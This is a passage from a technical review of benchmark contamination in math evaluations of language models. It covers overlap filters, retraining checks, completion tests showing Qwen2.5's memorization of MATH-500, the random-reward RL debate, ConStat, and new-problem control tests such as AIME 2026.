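| 0.90 | 125 | 375 | 76.0% | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.85 | 250 | 250 | 76.0% | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

Thresholds of 0.90 and 0.85 have the same EPG, but 0.90 flags half as many problems and so has a higher z. The 125 extra problems that 0.85 flags are no easier for the model than the rest, so they look like false positives.

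The 2.1-point standard error is conservative because the unflagged problems are part of the full test, so the two scores tend to move together. If an evaluator drew 375 of these 500 problems at random, the difference between their score and the full score would have a standard error of only about 1.0 point.

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues applied the method to 13 benchmarks and seven models, using word-matching filters. For GSM8K and MATH, they found a significant gain with only one type of filter, which measures the longest run of tokens that a problem shares with the training data, as a fraction of the whole problem. The best thresholds were about 0.1 for GSM8K and 0.2 for MATH. Filters that added up all the shared runs did worse, and the researchers note that math word problems often match training data in short, meaningless snippets such as "a mosaic with chips of".

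The gain also depended on the model. With the filter, gains on GSM8K were significant for all four Llama models but for none of the three Pythia models. In one GSM8K problem, Henry has to assemble 57 cars and 73 motorcycles and count the leftover wheels. The closest match in the training data mentioned 84 cars and 73 motorcycles, which suggests it was the same problem with a number changed. The two larger Llama models solved the problem and the two smaller ones did not. Larger models may benefit from overlaps that don't help smaller ones, though one problem is weak evidence for this.

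ConTAM has the same weakness as any comparison of flagged and unflagged problems. In the invented example, the highest z is at a threshold of 0.90, even though most of the 3.5-point EPG there comes from easier problems. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues warn that a search through unsuitable metrics may favour one that flags easy items. Their small pilot with embeddings missed too many overlaps, and they left that approach for later work.

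The risk of favouring easy problems is probably higher with embeddings, since high similarity often just means that a problem is routine. An evaluator could reduce this risk by subtracting an uncontaminated model's EPG at each threshold. Choosing the threshold with the largest effect also tends to exaggerate the effect, because chance differences influence the choice. Plotting the EPG at every threshold, as ConTAM does, is more informative than reporting only the highest value.

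### Retraining without the overlap

Training-side filtering avoids most of these problems because every model is scored on the whole test. NVIDIA kept all 500 MATH-500 problems, whereas a test-side filter would have removed a quarter of them. Training-side filtering also removes little training data. In the audit by Li and colleagues, 145 DeepScaleR items matched the 67 flagged test problems. Removing those items would shrink the training set by 0.36%, while removing the flagged problems would shrink the test by 13.4%.

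A training-side filter protects only the tests that the developer includes. The *K2-Horizon* developers included 208 benchmarks in their scan but removed matching documents only for the 18 on which they report results. Someone who later runs one of the other 190 would have to check for overlap and filter the test. The same is true of any benchmark released after training that reuses older problems.

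Retraining also gives stronger evidence about the effect of contamination than dividing the test does. If a developer trains the same model with and without the flagged items, both versions are scored on the same test, so differences in difficulty can't affect the comparison. *DataComp-LM* reports that, across most benchmarks, there was no clear relation between the amount of overlap and the change in score when the researchers left flagged items out of the test. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, looked like an exception, but the model's score did not fall when they removed the HellaSwag matches from the training data and retrained it.

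Li and colleagues ran a similar check in math. They removed every DeepScaleR question that any of their five checks had matched, including false positives, and retrained the model. Its average over six math tests was 55.2, compared with 55.0 in the main experiment and 43.7 for the best result without training. The average combines success with one, eight and 32 attempts per problem.

The new run was not an exact repeat, and only some of its settings are still available. The six-test average is also not very sensitive to this kind of contamination. If contamination had raised accuracy on the 67 flagged problems by 10 points, the MATH-500 score would have risen by 1.3 points and the average by only 0.2. Repeated runs with the training data in a different order varied by more than that.

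Comparing the two training sets allows a more direct check. The self-trained model's first-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 was 77.2% after training on DeepScaleR questions and 78.1% after training on OpenThoughts-Math, which had no flagged overlap. With GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards correct answers, accuracy was 80.9% with DeepScaleR and 76.3% with OpenThoughts-Math.

DeepScaleR's 4.6-point advantage on MATH-500 is close to its average advantage of 4.9 points on the four tests where the audit found no overlap with either training set. DeepScaleR therefore seems to have been the better training set for GRPO, and the MATH-500 result shows no extra gain from the overlap. But three of those four tests have only 30 or 40 problems, so a gain of a few points from contamination could still have gone unnoticed.

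When a filter removes a large share of the training data, the retrained model may also do worse because it has less useful data to learn from. A third training run can separate the two effects by removing the same number of unflagged problems, matched by subject and difficulty, instead of the flagged ones. If both models' scores fall by the same amount, the drop comes from having less training data. If the filtered model's score falls further, the flagged items had a specific effect on the test score. The developer should repeat each run with several random seeds, since the order of the training data alone can produce differences of a point or less.

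## What does the filter miss when pretraining data is hidden?

A similarity filter can only search text that its user has. Many researchers fine-tune an open-weight model whose developer has not released its pretraining data. They can filter their fine-tuning dataset, usually a public one, carefully and still not know whether the pretraining data contained the test problems. Other methods can detect some of these leaks, but none can prove that a model is uncontaminated.

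Searches of public pretraining data do find test problems. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) searched the training text of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for passages from the middle of MATH-500 problems. Of the 346 problems long enough for a 15-word passage, 183 had a match. Of the 219 long enough for a 25-word passage, which is very unlikely to match by chance, 77 did. Outsiders can't run the same search on a model whose training data is unpublished.

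### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for memorized problems in Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. They gave a model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a problem, had it continue with the most probable token at each step, and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, continued with a different problem.

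The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60%.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC (a competition below AIME) | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
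| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last two tests appeared after the Qwen2.5 models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only 60% of the text, and 72.2% when given all of it. On LiveMathBench, it correctly answered 2% of the incomplete problems and 7% of the complete ones.

The developers of Qwen2.5-Math filtered their training data by word matching, so the memorized problems must have passed that filter or come from text it did not cover.

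### How reliable is the completion test?

A model can sometimes complete a problem it has never seen, because the ending is predictable. Anand measured how often this happens with seven open-weight models and the 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026. Given the first 80% of the text, the models completed 8.6% of the problems exactly. AIME's stock endings help explain this, since "Find m+n" may be all that remains. On AIME 2026, which is newer than all seven models, the rate was still 6.2%. Given only 40% or 60% of the text, the models completed none of the problems exactly, so predictable endings are unlikely to explain the 54.6% rate for MATH-500.

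Completion rates depend on the length of the ending too. Anand also counted near-exact completions, using a score for how much of the true ending appears in the right order. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, passed the cut-off on 31.5% of MATH-500 problems whose endings had at most eight words, but on only 5.5% of those whose endings had 25 or more. MinervaMath's endings are about twice as long as MATH-500's, so its low rates in the table are partly due to length.

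To separate memorized problems from predictable ones, Anand counted a completion only if models from other families did badly on the same problem. With 60% of a problem's text given, 11.4% of MATH-500 problems met this criterion for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with at most 1.6% for any model outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family.

The test can also miss leaks. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, completed 2.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly, while its parent completed 54.6%. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found a similar drop in Qwen3, from 43.6% for the 14-billion-parameter base model to 7.4% after post-training. A low completion rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean, because a model can lose the ability to reproduce a text and still keep the advantage of having trained on it. A researcher should also test the original base model if it is available.

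### Reinforcement learning with wrong rewards

Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers, while Llama models hardly improved. Wu, Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether the training brought out memorized answers or Qwen2.5 was good enough at math to benefit from almost any training.

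Wu, Zhang and colleagues first reproduced the finding that random rewards, and rewards for common wrong answers, clearly raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy but did little for Llama's accuracy or lowered it. Much of Qwen's gain came from the prompt format. Before this training, Qwen scored 50.6% on problems in the usual chat format and 72.2% without it, and training mostly brought it back to the higher score.

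They then needed problems that no model could have seen. They wrote a program that combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into random arithmetic expressions. The resulting test, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems for each length from one to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

The answer is about 8586.0004. A model seldom gets every decimal right, so the researchers gave partial credit. For a model's answer a and the correct answer b, the reward was

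r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

with a tiny constant added to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. If the correct answer is 100 and the model answers 100.2, the reward is 0.899.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on the other 300, running five-step and ten-step problems separately. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers gave at most small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these largely disappeared on ten-step problems. Reversing the rewards quickly ruined the model's performance. They concluded that the earlier gains came from contamination, since strong ability should have helped on the new problems too.

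Under one proposed mechanism, random rewards can strengthen outputs to which the model already assigns high probability, including memorized answers. The training method limits how much one update can raise a token's probability, here to 1.2 times its old value. A token at 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6, but for a token at 0.85 the limit would be 1.02. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the limit doesn't restrict that token.

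The comparison is weakened because RandomCalculation is not only newer than MATH-500 but also requires long exact arithmetic and a different reward. Random rewards might fail on RandomCalculation because the model is less sure of its answers, whether or not it memorized MATH-500.

### Replies and later findings

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that wrong rewards work wherever a model is already good at a task. They used KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks designed to need little prior knowledge. Neither model in the table below, which gives accuracy in percent, completed any of KOR-Bench's Operation or Puzzle problems from partial text.

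| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | Qwen2.5-7B, Puzzle | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8 | 27.2 | 0.8 | 60.4 |
| Correct answers | 71.0 | 82.4 | 16.8 | 76.0 |
| Random | 57.5 | 53.6 | 1.2 | 69.2 |
| Incorrect answers | 57.0 | 60.8 | 0.4 | 70.0 |
| Correct format only | 55.3 | 37.2 | 0.8 | 68.8 |

Random rewards helped both models on the Operation tasks, which showed no sign of a leak, but did almost nothing on the puzzles, which Qwen2.5-7B could hardly solve. Rewarding only the correct format accounts for most of the gain from random rewards on MATH-500, but less than half of Qwen's gain on Operation.

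In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and concluded that contamination alone can't explain them. They dispute the proposed mechanism too, because in their analysis the limit on updates gives no useful learning signal by itself and mainly makes the model more certain of its answers.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports the memorization account. As the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with incorrect rewards, it became better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text. Llama and OLMo became worse at both. The researchers traced the effect to a few middle layers of the network and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting neurons there. However, they counted a problem as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and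 right afterwards, which assumes part of what they set out to show.

The cause of the gains is still in dispute, but none of these replies shows that MATH-500 was absent from Qwen2.5's training data. Wu, Wang and colleagues got the same 21.2% completion rate for Qwen2.5-7B and marked its math results as potentially contaminated. So a researcher who fine-tunes Qwen2.5 on perfectly filtered data still can't call its MATH-500 score uncontaminated.

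### Comparing scores with a reference test

ConStat, which Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, introduced, looks for contamination in scores alone. It needs no training data and, unlike a comparison of flagged and unflagged problems, no list of suspected leaks. The evaluator chooses a reference test similar to the benchmark and runs a group of other models on both. A curve fitted to their scores, H, converts a reference score into the benchmark score one would expect. The estimated inflation for the tested model is

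δ = benchmark score − H(reference score)

In one illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference test. Based on other models' results, its expected benchmark score is 37%, but it scores 72%, so δ is 35 points. The reference test can be harder or easier than the benchmark because the curve accounts for differences in difficulty. To check whether δ could be due to chance, the method repeats the calculation with randomly resampled models and problems.

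The reference test determines what kind of inflation the method can find. Reworded benchmark problems reveal models that memorized the exact text. New problems of the same kind also reveal models that learned the individual problems in any wording. A different benchmark for the same skill can reveal models that do well only on one style of test.

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev tested the method on 61 models that they had deliberately contaminated with half of a benchmark, using four benchmarks including GSM8K. With new problems as the reference, it detected 98.4% of the models. Its estimates of score inflation closely matched the true inflation, which they measured on the other half of the benchmark. They then applied it to published models and estimated that Mistral 7B's GSM8K score of 39.0% was about 8 points too high.

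The method needs scores from many models (the researchers used 20) and a good reference test. If most of those models have also seen the benchmark, their scores raise the expected score and hide the inflation. This is a serious risk with a test as old as MATH. A poor reference test can also create a false alarm. When MathQA, a multiple-choice test, served as the reference for GSM8K, the estimated inflation for Microsoft's small Phi-2 model was 39 points. The researchers suspect that Phi-2 did badly on MathQA because it had to choose an option without first working out the answer. The method also can't identify which problems leaked, and on a test of 30 problems, an inflation of 8 points would be indistinguishable from noise.

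### New problems and control tests

Testing on new problems avoids the question of what a model has seen, if the problems are really new. In *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, Mahdavi, Li and colleagues (2025) built a test from dated posts on the Art of Problem Solving forum. Every model they tried did worse on problems from 2024 than on those from 2023, by between 2.4% and 23.6%. Contamination of the older problems may explain the drop, but so could a change in difficulty.

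People also post old problems on forums, so even a test made of recent posts needed a test-side filter. Of the forum problems from May to August 2024, 6.9% shared a run of 10 words with Numina, a public training set released that July. For early 2023, the share was 13.2%. The researchers removed such overlaps from the test with an even stricter word-matching filter. Human checkers also marked 5% of a sample of the forum answers as wrong.

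A program can generate as many new problems as an evaluator wants and calculate the answers. RandomCalculation does this with ordinary arithmetic. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) takes calculations from GSM8K and changes the rules, for example by making + mean multiplication. Each random seed gives a different test, and anyone with the seed can recreate it. Average scores varied little across five seeds. But about 20% of the answers are also right under normal rules, as with 2 + 2 and 2 × 2. Both tests cover only arithmetic, so they provide little evidence about performance on geometry or competition problems, and a developer can still train a model on the generator's output.

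A control test, like the related tests Spiesberger and colleagues used, can help show whether a gain on an old benchmark is general. It should cover the same field at a similar difficulty, with problems the model can't have seen. Yan and colleagues used LiveMathBench this way. Scores on the same questions rose slightly whether rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which they attribute mainly to better formatting. But LiveMathBench is a poor match for MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only 7 of its 100 problems, so a real improvement on medium-difficulty problems might not show up there.

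### The AIME 2026 problem

The simplest control is an exam held after the model's release. *Seirênes* (2026), a paper on training models to reason despite distractions, uses AIME 2026 this way because its Qwen models came out in 2024 and 2025. AIME 2025 is a valid check only for the 2024 model. The paper is more careful about IMO-Bench, a newer collection of olympiad-level problems that can include old ones.

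A new exam can also contain problems that were already in older training data. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) prepared fine-tuning data from NuminaMath-TIR, a collection of math problems with worked solutions. Sheikh used the version from the training data for Tülu 3, whose developers had already decontaminated it in 2024, and searched its 58,674 distinct problems again using exact matching, shared 13-grams and a paraphrase search with matches reviewed by hand. The 91 matches included two paraphrased MATH-500 problems and a word-for-word copy of one AIME 2026 problem.

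The problem was therefore in a public dataset more than a year before the exam. Tülu 3's developers could not have matched it to the exam and removed it, because the exam did not exist yet. A model released in 2025 could have trained on the problem, although its release date would suggest that the whole exam was new to it. One problem is worth 3.3 points on a 30-problem exam. Sheikh removed all 91 matches from the training data and left the AIME problem out of the test.

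A dataset is only decontaminated relative to a list of tests and a date. An unchanged subset of NuminaMath-TIR could pass a check against every test available in 2024 and fail a check against a newer test in 2026. A dataset's documentation should therefore name the tests, the date and the matching method. If a model's pretraining data is hidden, only its developer can check that data against a newer test.
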